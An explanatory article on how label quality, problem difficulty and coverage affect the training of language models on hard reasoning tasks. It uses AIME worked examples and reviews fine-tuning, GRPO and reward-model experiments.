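# What makes supervision good for hard reasoning tasks: label quality, difficulty and coverage

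## How models are trained on reasoning problems, and what the annotator supplies

Supervision is the information that people or programs give a model during training about which outputs are correct. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it first learns to do so from a very large collection of ordinary writing. Developers then train it further on particular tasks. For mathematics, programming and science, they use problems that come with a worked solution, a final answer or a judgement on the model's own attempts. The annotator is the person or model that supplies these labels. Researchers call a model that writes solutions a teacher.

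The arrangement works well while the annotator can solve the problems. Once the problems become too hard, many labels are wrong, or the annotator keeps to easier problems, or the solutions all follow a few familiar methods. The model being trained may be more capable than its annotator, so it won't necessarily inherit every defect in the labels. How much it inherits depends on the kind of label and the training method.

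### A problem the annotator usually gets wrong

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students in the United States, with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers. In question 13 on one of the 2024 papers, p is the smallest prime whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some positive integer n, and the task is to find the smallest positive integer m for which p² divides m⁴ + 1.

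*2024 AIME I Problem 13*, a page from the mathematics teaching programme LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives the following worked solution. If an odd prime p divides n⁴ + 1, then p − 1 must be a multiple of 8, and the smallest such prime is 17 (p = 2 fails separately). The remainders 2, 8, 9 and 15 are the only four whose fourth power equals −1 modulo 17. Each extends to one solution modulo 17² = 289, which gives 155, 110, 179 and 134. The answer is the smallest of these, 110.

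Most contestants fail questions like this. In *Analysis of 2010 AIME Results*, the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, counted 801 correct answers to that year's question 13 among 6,528 contestants, or 12%. An annotator at the contestants' level would get such a problem wrong about nine times in ten. A wrong solution can be nearly all correct, as when someone extends the remainder 2, finds 155 and stops there.

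Checking is much easier than solving here. Since 110⁴ + 1 = 146,410,001 = 289 × 506,609, a single multiplication confirms that 110 has the required property. The number 155 passes the same test, so the multiplication does not show that 110 is the smallest such number, but a short program can check that by trying every smaller candidate. An annotator who could never have found the solution can therefore still recognise the right answer. But a long proof in words has no equivalent check, and a person who could not have written it may also miss a gap in it. Stored answers can be wrong too. The official portal at first gave 384 for question 12 on the same paper, as the mathematics school Areteem (2024) noted, but the right answer is 385.

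### Supervised fine-tuning: the annotator writes solutions

In supervised fine-tuning the annotator writes out a full solution to each problem and the model learns to reproduce it. The training program goes through the written solution token by token. At each position it computes the probability that the model currently assigns to the annotator's token, given the problem and everything written so far, and then adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability. For a problem q and a solution of T tokens y₁ … y_T, training minimises

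$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where π_θ is the model with parameters θ. No term in this sum refers to whether the final answer is right. The solution that ends in 155 pulls on the model exactly as hard as the one that ends in 110.

The model also learns from the sound steps in a solution that fails at the end. This helps explain a surprising result in *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024), where a model trained on hard problems could outperform one trained on flawless solutions to easier subproblems, even when 90% of the solutions to the hard problems were wrong.

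Writing solutions is expensive, and annotators find it difficult when the problems are hard. Training also uses many solutions. For example, for *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 776,000 problems with solutions.

### Reinforcement learning: the annotator supplies an answer or a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards asks for less. The annotator supplies only a reference answer for each problem, or a checker, and the model writes the solutions itself. *SpeCal* (2026) gives the standard reward: 1 if the final answer extracted from an attempt equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. In programming, a suite of tests takes the place of the reference answer. One round of training proceeds in four steps:

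1. The model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, a number that measures how the attempt compares with the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

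The most common way to compute the advantage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For the i-th attempt, with reward r_i,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Take a group of eight attempts at the AIME problem, two of which reach 110. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the variance as the average squared distance from the mean, which here is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

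For yes-or-no rewards the formula simplifies. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a group of N attempts with k correct has a standard deviation of √((k/N)(1 − k/N)), and from this one can work out the advantages for any group of eight:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
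| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

GRPO pushes the model harder towards a successful attempt when successes are rarer. On difficult problems this is useful if the checker is right, but it is harmful if the checker accepts a lone wrong attempt, which also receives 2.65. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. When all eight attempts fail, the problem contributes nothing.

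GRPO also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If a model makes an unjustified leap in the middle of a solution and still arrives at 110, training reinforces the leap along with the rest. To keep each update small, the training program limits the credit it gives for changing a token's probability, and DeepSeek's version adds a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself.

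The best-known example of training without written solutions is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained a base model on 16 attempts per question, with rewards for correct final answers, for programs that passed their tests, and for following a set format. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that written solutions cap a model at the level of the people who wrote them and discourage it from finding better methods. The AIME gain does not settle this, because it compares R1-Zero with its base model and not with a model trained on human solutions. R1-Zero's text was also hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning when it trained the finished R1, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM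 Post-Training* (2024).

### Solve rate and pass@k

Since a model's attempts vary, one attempt says little about whether a problem is within reach. The solve rate is the share of a model's attempts at a given problem that are correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For independent attempts with solve rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A solve rate of 25% gives a pass@8 of 90%. A solve rate of 1% gives a pass@16 of only 15%, so a training program that samples 16 attempts would usually get no successes. Averaged over a test set, pass@1 is the mean solve rate, which papers normally report as accuracy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from 16 attempts per problem and calls it avg@16.

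A model's accuracy can be much lower than its pass@k. The research organisation Epoch AI placed competition problems on a common scale of difficulty and found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored a little over 67% on those rated 6 to 7, yet solved every one of them at least once in four tries. The model could solve these problems but not reliably, and counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded would have hidden this.

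### Label quality, difficulty and coverage

Label quality is the extent to which the labels are correct. For written solutions, it has two measures. The outcome error rate is the share of solutions whose final answer is wrong. The step-wise error rate is the average share of steps that are illogical or irrelevant, not counting steps that only carry an earlier wrong value forward. The solution that stops at 155 counts as an error in the first measure but barely affects the second. For reinforcement learning, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) separates two faults that papers often treat as one. The reference answer may be wrong, as with the 384 above, or the checker may misjudge an attempt even though the reference is right, as when it rejects "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2".

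A question's difficulty depends on who is trying to solve it. Question 13 is hard for contestants, 12% of whom solve it, and it is hard for a given model if that model's solve rate is low. A question may be hard for contestants but not for the model, or the reverse.

Coverage can refer to solution methods or to problem types. Coverage of solution methods is how many of the possible ways of solving a problem appear in the training data. If every solution to question 13 extends remainders from 17 to 289, and none searches the numbers from 1 upwards, the set covers one method for that question. Coverage of problem types is the range of kinds of problem in the data. A set full of algebra and number theory with no geometry covers that range poorly, however many solutions it has for each problem.

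### How researchers imitate a limited annotator

The case in which the annotator cannot produce the right label is no longer hypothetical. Epoch AI's plot of model scores on its difficulty scale includes gold-medal-equivalent results by unreleased models at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for high-school students. The 2025 olympiad had no problem rated below 7 on that scale. An annotator who fails question 13 of the AIME is very unlikely to be able to write solutions to such problems.

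To measure the effect of bad labels, however, experimenters must know the right answers, so they have to use problems that somebody can solve and pretend that the annotator cannot. They do this in three ways.

Experimenters can control the error rate by corrupting good labels. He and colleagues assembled 42,274 hard problems with correct solutions, collected a wrong solution to each from a language model, and replaced correct solutions with wrong ones in steps of ten percentage points, from 0% to 100%. Rahman and colleagues did the equivalent for reference answers, corrupting up to 90% of them. But these errors are distributed differently from those of real annotators, who fail most on the hardest problems and tend to repeat the same mistake. Zhu and Kang make a similar point when they describe real annotation errors as systematic and ambiguous. Some supposedly wrong labels also turn out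 to be correct. When He and colleagues inspected 60 of their wrong solutions by hand, six did not qualify, most of them because they were correct. Zhu and Kang sampled 20 supposedly incorrect reference answers from an influential earlier simulation and found that eight were right.

Some experiments use a weaker model as the annotator. Its errors arise naturally from the difficulty of the problems, and experimenters can test for weak-to-strong generalisation, in which the stronger model ends up better than its annotator. These experiments leave out the human annotator, and a small model's mistakes may be quite unlike a tired expert's. The stronger model may also have already read correct solutions to similar problems. Not every experiment with a model as annotator trains a stronger model on a weaker one's labels. He et al. compared several teachers, but the model they trained had 8 billion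 parameters and one of the teachers had 70 billion, so they studied the effect of bad labels rather than weak-to-strong training.

Studies of easy-to-hard generalization train a model on easier problems with sound labels and test it on harder ones, to imitate an annotator who declines to label problems that are too difficult. The imitation is imperfect because the model's pretraining text very likely contained hard competition problems with solutions. The hard test problems also tend to come from the same competitions and textbooks as the easy ones, whereas problems that no one has solved may differ from easy problems in kind as well as difficulty.

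Experimenters often drop the hardest problems for practical reasons, whichever training method they use. Rahman and colleagues kept only training problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This filter makes sense if the aim is an informative reward, but it removes the problems that the model failed on every attempt.

### The test sets that recur

Nearly all of the experiments report results on a handful of public test sets, most of them mathematical:

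- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH consists of high-school competition problems, graded from level 1 to level 5 by difficulty.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the test portion of MATH.
- AIME, as a test set, is one year's competition questions. *AIME 2025* has 30 problems, so one problem more or less moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.
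- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and many papers use its most carefully vetted part, GPQA-Diamond.

The school-level sets are now largely too easy for the strongest models. Epoch AI found that publicly available models of the GPT-5 generation already scored above 95% on competition problems rated 5 or lower. Studies of supervision mostly use much smaller models, often with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, whose scores on these tests can still rise or fall.

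## Wrong answers and wrong steps in written solutions

An annotator who cannot solve a hard problem can still attempt all of it and submit a solution that probably ends in a wrong answer, or solve smaller pieces of it and get most of them right. He et al. compared these two options using supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems from high-school courses, competitions and entrance exams.

### Whole problems against their pieces

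He and colleagues produced the pieces by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each hard problem with its correct solution and asking it to split the problem into two or three subtasks, each with its own solution. One example problem starts with an arithmetic sequence whose terms are all different, whose first term is 1, and whose first, second and fifth terms form a geometric sequence. The solver must find a formula for this sequence and another for a second sequence, then add up a third that combines them. In one of the subtasks, the solver only has to write the formula for the nth term of an arithmetic sequence with first term 1 and common difference 2.

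This subtask gives the difference as 2, which solvers of the full problem have to work out. They must turn the sentence about the geometric sequence into (1 + d)² = 1 + 4d, find that d is 0 or 2, and reject 0 because the terms are all different.

GPT-4o-mini also removed subtasks that lacked a necessary condition, took fewer than three steps or nearly repeated the full problem. That left 42,274 hard problems and 67,328 subtasks. In a small sample, solutions averaged 13 steps for hard problems and about 6 for subtasks.

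To collect wrong solutions, He and colleagues had a language model attempt each problem three times and kept only the hard ones, which it failed at least once. They identify this model as GPT-4o when describing their method, but as GPT-4o-mini in later passages. The discrepancy matters because GPT-4o-mini is the benchmark in their comparison of teachers.

He and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 164,162 easier examples to teach it to follow instructions and do school mathematics, then trained it for two passes over either the hard problems or the subtasks. They repeated this at each of the eleven outcome error rates, from 0% to 100%. The test sets were MATH-500, 213 olympiad-level problems, 163 problems from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology (JEE-Bench), 220 from the American SAT, and 118 from the Gaokao,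 China's college entrance exam.

Training on whole problems gave better results on all five test sets. Training on solutions to hard problems, of which 90% had wrong answers, beat training on subtask solutions, of which 10% had wrong answers, by about 11 points on MATH and by 16.9 points (20 of 118 problems) on the Gaokao set.

The outcome error rate made little difference to MATH accuracy. Across the eleven error rates, accuracy varied by 4.6 points for models trained on hard problems and by 9.4 points for those trained on subtasks. A score near 45% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so eleven equally good models could easily spread over 4.6 points by chance. The experiment therefore found no measurable effect on MATH accuracy from wrong final answers to the hard problems.

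### Counting wrong steps

He and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the solutions, in the step-wise error rate. For N solutions it is

$$\text{step-wise error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e_i}{s_i},$$

where solution i has s_i steps, of which e_i are wrong (steps that only carry an error forward do not count).

Here are two invented ten-step solutions to the AIME problem about m⁴ + 1. Both end in a wrong answer instead of the correct one, 110. Crosses mark the steps that count as errors.

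| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An odd prime that divides n⁴ + 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 | The same |
| 2 | The smallest such prime is 17 | The same |
| 3 | The remainders 2, 8, 9 and 15 work modulo 17 | m = 4 works for 17, because 4² + 1 = 17 ✗ |
| 4 | 2 extends to 155 modulo 289 | Adding 17 gives another, 21 |
| 5 | 8 extends to 127 ✗ | Adding 17 again gives 38 |
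| 6 | 9 extends to 289 − 127 = 162 | Any number that works for 17 also works for 17² ✗ |
| 7 | 15 extends to 289 − 155 = 134 | 289 is odd, so m must be odd ✗ |
| 8 | There are no other candidates below 289 | 289 has three digits ✗ |
| 9 | The smallest of the four is 127 | Of 4, 21 and 38, only 21 is odd |
| 10 | The answer is 127 | The answer is 21 |

Solution A contains one slip, and steps 6, 9 and 10 only carry it forward, so its step-wise error rate is 1/10 = 10%. Solution B has three illogical steps and one irrelevant step, so its rate is 4/10 = 40%. A data set of these two solutions would have an outcome error rate of 100% and a step-wise error rate of 25%.

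A weakness of the measure is that it depends on how the writer divides a solution into steps. One problem that He and colleagues marked by hand asks for the possible values of a sum of five terms, each 1 or −1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model, wrote out eight similar cases and made an addition mistake in each, so eight of its twelve steps count as wrong. If it had treated the eight cases as two groups, the same misunderstanding would have produced only two wrong steps.

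He et al. suggest that step errors may help explain why supervision on whole hard problems works better than supervision on subtasks. In their sample, solutions to hard problems averaged 1.36 wrong steps out of 13.08 (10%), and solutions to subtasks averaged 1.14 out of 5.96 (19%). So at the same outcome error rate, the subtask solutions contain proportionally more wrong steps.

But this cannot account for their most striking comparison. If those averages describe the wrong solutions, and right solutions contain no wrong steps, then the hard set with 90% wrong answers had about 9% wrong steps overall, and the subtask set with 10% wrong answers had about 2%. The hard set did better by 11 points despite having nearly five times the share of wrong steps, so it must have had some other advantage. Whole problems may have helped by showing how to get from the question to a plan, which the subtask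 about the common difference leaves out. Quantity may also have helped, since 42,274 solutions of 13 steps contain about 37% more steps than 67,328 solutions of 6. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Five teachers with similar outcome error rates

Step errors are a better-supported explanation of why some teachers are worse than others. He and colleagues had four more models write one solution to each hard problem, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each model's solutions, and compared each result with that of the GPT-4o-mini set whose outcome error rate was closest. They then read 60 wrong solutions from each teacher and counted the wrong steps. The last column below is the product of the outcome error rate and the step error rate in those wrong solutions. This generously assumes that solutions with right answers contain no wrong steps.

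| Teacher | Outcome error rate | Step-wise error rate of wrong solutions | Wrong steps in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% (set by the experimenters) | 11.7% | 11% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82% | 30.2% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% | 31% |
| Command-R-2024-08 | 87.7% | 40.0% | 35% |
| Command-R-2024-03 | 91.3% | 62.6% | 57% |

A student model trained on solutions from Cohere's Command-R-2024-08 scored 32.8% on MATH, while one trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions scored 44.8%, even though GPT-4o-mini's set had slightly more wrong answers. Training on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions gave worse results than training on a GPT-4o-mini set in which every answer was wrong. The solutions from Command-R-2024-03 were so poor that training on GPT-4o-mini's subtasks gave better results on four of the five test sets, so in that case an annotator would have done better to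 label only the subtasks. He and colleagues found a gap of up to 30% on MATH between teachers with similar outcome error rates.

The ordering fits the idea that wrong steps cause the harm, but the evidence is thin, with only five teachers and a rate for each that rests on 60 hand-marked solutions. The teachers also differ in many other ways, such as how fully they explain each step, how they lay out a solution and how much they write. A student might score higher just because it learned a clear style from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's set is also an artificial mixture of right and wrong solutions in a proportion that He and colleagues chose, while the other sets contain whatever each teacher wrote. In their list of limitations, He and colleagues propose a cleaner test, which is to add wrong steps to one teacher's solutions.

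### Adding the subtasks to the whole problems

An annotator need not choose between whole problems and pieces. He and colleagues trained on hard problems and their subtasks together, at several combinations of error rates, and concluded that the mixture usually beats hard problems alone. The averages over the five test sets show how small the gain is:

| Outcome error rate of hard problems | Hard problems alone | With subtasks, 10% wrong | With subtasks, 0% wrong |
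|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.9% | not usable | 35.2% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 80% | not usable | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Two cells are empty because the preprint reports identical figures for them on all five test sets. One must be a copy of the other, and since we don't know which, we can't use either as evidence. At 50%, where the comparison is intact, adding subtasks raises the score by 0.6 points. On MATH, the mixture with 10% wrong subtasks scored 48.6% against 47.8%, a difference of four problems in 500. The hard problems alone gave a score 2.5 points higher with half their answers wrong than with a fifth wrong. The extra errors are unlikely to have caused that gain, so a difference of 0.6 points is well within the noise.

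He and colleagues also checked whether the mixture helps only because the model sees more text. Doubling the number of passes over the hard problems with 50% wrong answers lowered the average to 33.0%, and adding reworded copies of them gave 34.6%. Both are below the 36.0% reached with subtasks, so on average subtasks were a better use of extra training than repetition. On MATH, however, the reworded copies scored within one problem of the subtasks.

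The quality of the hard solutions mattered far more than the presence of subtasks. With subtasks in the mixture, the student taught by GPT-4o-mini scored 46.8% on MATH, compared with 31.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct's student and 24.6% for Command-R-2024-03's. The table with these figures lists Command-R-2024-03 with its sister model's outcome error rate, and it gives 61.0% on the SAT set for a mixture that scores 66.8% elsewhere in the paper. The gaps on MATH are too wide for slips of that size to explain.

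All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning of one 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. He et al. say they have yet to try other subjects, such as science, or other training methods.

### Wrong digits against steps in the wrong order

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also tests the effect of deliberately damaging one teacher's solutions, but uses long reasoning traces, in which a model tries an approach, notices a problem, goes back and checks its result. The researchers took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and damaged them in different ways. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests: MATH-500, AIME 2024, the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions and OlympiadBench.

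| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that all end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct traces with 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| Correct traces with all digits random | 2.7% |
| Correct traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Traces with all reasoning deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Traces with all steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

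Training on traces with wrong answers gave most of the improvement that training on correct traces did. The 3.2-point gap between them is uncertain, because three AIME questions account for 2.5 points of it. Other results in the same experiment vary by similar amounts with no clear reason. For example, removing a fifth of the phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again" gave 62.3%, removing half gave 65.9%, and removing all of them gave 63.0%.

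Disordered steps were much more harmful. The model trained on fully shuffled traces did no better than before training, and the models trained on traces with deleted or swapped steps did worse, even though Li and colleagues left the correct final write-up at the end of every trace intact. The model trained on shuffled traces began over 92% of its answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", with nothing yet to reconsider. A model trained on swapped steps would announce a second case without having given a first.

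A short calculation helps explain why fine-tuning on text with mostly random digits does not ruin a model's arithmetic. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9. The original digit then appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and each of the other nine with probability 0.07. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards these frequencies, so the right digit remains more than five times as likely as any other. At 100% replacement, every digit has probability 0.1, so the right one is no more likely than the rest, and accuracy falls to 2.7%. This is a simplification, because a model that assigned only 37% to each right digit would rarely finish a long calculation correctly. Presumably a few thousand traces do not push the model that far from the arithmetic it already knew.

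Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does, while He and colleagues found wrong steps very harmful. The two studies tested different faults. A random digit makes a step false but leaves the argument intact, like the slip that produced 127 in the table above. Many of the errors He and colleagues counted in weak teachers are breaks in the argument, like the claim that any number that works for 17 also works for 17². Li and colleagues never inserted steps with plausible but wrong logic. They also did not count the bad steps in their wrong-answer traces, which came from a strong reasoning model and may have been mostly sound. Together, the studies suggest that arithmetic slips do little harm and broken reasoning does a lot. A direct test would hold the teacher fixed and add logical errors in controlled amounts.

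### Does it pay to throw wrong solutions away?

If wrong answers do so little harm, removing them should bring little benefit. The largest test of this is *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an open project to build training data for reasoning models. It ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and scored it on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. To study filtering, the project had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from those that remained.

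Training on a random half of the mathematics answers gave an average of 64.8% on the three mathematics tests. Training only on answers that a GPT model had verified gave 61.4%, 3.4 points lower, with a standard error of about one point on each figure. Training on all 63,200 answers gave 65.6%. For code and science, some filters did slightly better, but none clearly beat using all the answers, and Guha and colleagues dropped the filtering step from their final recipe.

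One plausible reason that checking answers made things worse is that a teacher's wrong answers cluster on the hardest questions, so filtering them out leaves an easier set. Guha and colleagues found elsewhere in the same project that harder questions are more useful. Selecting the mathematics questions that drew the longest responses from a language model, a rough sign of difficulty, raised average scores by about 4 points over random selection. The verifying model may also have rejected correct answers. The experiment is a limited guide to weak annotators, since DeepSeek-R1 is a strong teacher and presumably gave far fewer wrong answers than the 80 or 90% in He and colleagues' sets.

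Outside mathematics, *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) studied solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. It used *Date Understanding*, a multiple-choice test about calendar dates on which a model can often pick the right option by luck. Training on a hand-picked subset of right-answer solutions whose reasoning was also sound gave results 5 to 11% worse than training on every solution with a right answer. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between quality and quantity, since stricter selection leaves fewer examples.

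Guha and colleagues' comparison of teachers also suggests that step errors don't explain every difference between teachers. On mathematics tests, students trained on QwQ-32B's answers to mathematics questions averaged 71.6%, against 64.8% for students of DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0% for students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. QwQ-32B was also the better teacher of code, although DeepSeek-R1 is stronger on several tests of code and science and beats it by 9% on the coding test CodeElo. Students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged only 0.5% on the coding tests, and wrong steps alone are unlikely to explain a score that low. Something in the form of its answers probably did not transfer to the students, and the same kind of mismatch could explain some of the gaps between He and colleagues' teachers.

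### Why a wrong solution can still teach

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model both the sound and the bad steps of a failed solution. Most of a solution like A is sound, and only the sentence about 127 teaches the model a mistake.

Mistakes also do more harm when many solutions share them. Suppose a hundred solutions to similar problems reach the same stage, and twelve of them go wrong there in twelve different ways. The model learns to favour the sound continuation, which appears in 88% of the examples, while each mistake appears in only 1%. If sixty of the hundred instead make the same mistake, such as stopping at 155 without extending the other three remainders, the model learns to make it too. Real annotators tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a data set of their work could do more harm than one would expect from its error rates.

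Written steps also carry information that a final answer lacks. *CoT Information*, a theoretical paper, develops a measure of how much the steps help a learner distinguish methods that behave differently, and shows that training on steps can require far fewer examples than training on answers alone. For example, consider finding the smallest positive m for which 25 divides m² + 1. Modulo 5 the remainders 2 and 3 work, and they extend to 7 and 18 modulo 25, so the answer is 7. A careless method that extends only the smallest remainder also gives 7, but on the AIME problem it gives 155, which is wrong. A learner cannot work out from the answer 7 alone which method to adopt. It can from a solution that writes out both 7 and 18 and compares them, even if the solution then copies the result down wrongly. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer comes without steps that could make up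 for the error.

Finally, much of what fine-tuning teaches may be a way of working that the model was already capable of. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* divides the AIME 2024 questions into four tiers of difficulty and finds that a model moves from the easy tier to the medium one by adopting the reasoning style of DeepSeek-R1. Similarly, Li and colleagues got about the same gains when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters. One attempt by their fine-tuned model was also roughly as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training, so fine-tuning had mostly made it reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The form of the training solutions mattered more than their correctness. Training on short solutions from a public data set lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces with wrong answers raised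 it to 88.6%.

If that account is right, wrong solutions help most when the model already has the ability and needs to learn how to use it. Li and colleagues' smallest gains are consistent with this. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts at each, and training it on correct long traces improved it only marginally.

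## Labels on individual steps, and graders trained on easier problems

An annotator who cannot solve a hard problem may still be able to judge a solution to it. Developers use such judgements to train a grader, which papers call a reward model. It is a language model that scores attempts instead of writing solutions. A grader can score attempts without a reference answer, so it could supervise a model on problems nobody has solved, but only if it remains accurate on problems harder than those it was trained on.

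### How the two kinds of grader work

An outcome reward model learns from final answers, and a process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. Either kind can read a solution one step at a time and output a number between 0 and 1 after each step. If r_t is the number after step t of a T-step solution, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z_t \log r_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-r_t)\big],$$

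where the label z_t is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". In an outcome model every step has the same label, which is 1 if the solution ended in the reference answer. In a process model the labels come from an annotator who reads the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first major mistake. Every step before it received a 1 and every later step a 0.

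In the table of two invented solutions, Solution A to the AIME problem goes wrong at step 5 and ends with the wrong answer, 127. Its ten outcome labels are all 0, even though the first four steps are sound. Its process labels are 1 for those four steps and 0 for the other six. A careless solution that reaches the right answer by luck has an outcome label of 1 for every step, including the wrong ones.

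The simplest use of a grader is to pick among many attempts at a test problem, which researchers call re-ranking. The step scores first have to become one score per attempt, usually the smallest of them or their product. The product penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, while the smallest score is 0.95 in both cases. Best-of-n then selects the attempt with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores R_i of all attempts that share a final answer a,

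$$W(a) = \sum_{i:\ \text{answer}_i = a} R_i,$$

and selects the answer with the largest total. Majority voting is the same with every R_i equal to 1.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), gives an example in which a robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours and the question is how many metres it covers in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36, came up in 139 attempts, many of which presumably mixed up hours and seconds. The right answer, 10, came up in only 99, so majority voting fails. Weighted voting succeeds because the scores of the attempts that reached 10 added up to 23.7, against 11.3 for those that reached 36.

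In reinforcement learning, the grader's score replaces or is added to the 1 or 0 from a checker. Uesato and colleagues also used a step grader while the model wrote solutions. At each step, the model generated 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. They then fine-tuned the model on the finished solutions.

### What step labels added on easier mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared final-answer supervision with step supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer. They also measured trace error, which is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step among 200 problems that each model got right. In the table, "prompted model" means one that had seen only five worked examples, and every grader also picked among 96 attempts at test time.

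| Training | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions, majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Prompted model, reinforcement learning on final answers, majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Same, with an outcome grader to pick | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted model, reinforcement learning on an outcome grader's scores | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuning, outcome grader to pick | 14.8% | 4.4% |
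| Fine-tuning, step grader to pick | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on an outcome grader's scores | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on a step grader's scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising only the final answer produced nearly as many right answers as supervising written solutions, and it used one to four tokens of labels per question instead of hundreds. But more of the right answers rested on faulty reasoning. In one, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the correct total of 12.

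The table does not show that good reasoning requires step labels. An outcome grader, trained only on final-answer labels, reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% when it supplied the rewards. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a grader than working out the answer, and they warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supports the point that such cases are rare in mathematics. On MATH-500, a Gemini model compared solutions with reference solutions and almost never found a mismatch between the answer and the reasoning.

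Uesato and colleagues tested their models on harder problems once, using pre-algebra questions from MATH, and the advantage did not extend to them. All the models gave wrong final answers 60 to 70% of the time, with no visible trend by type of supervision.

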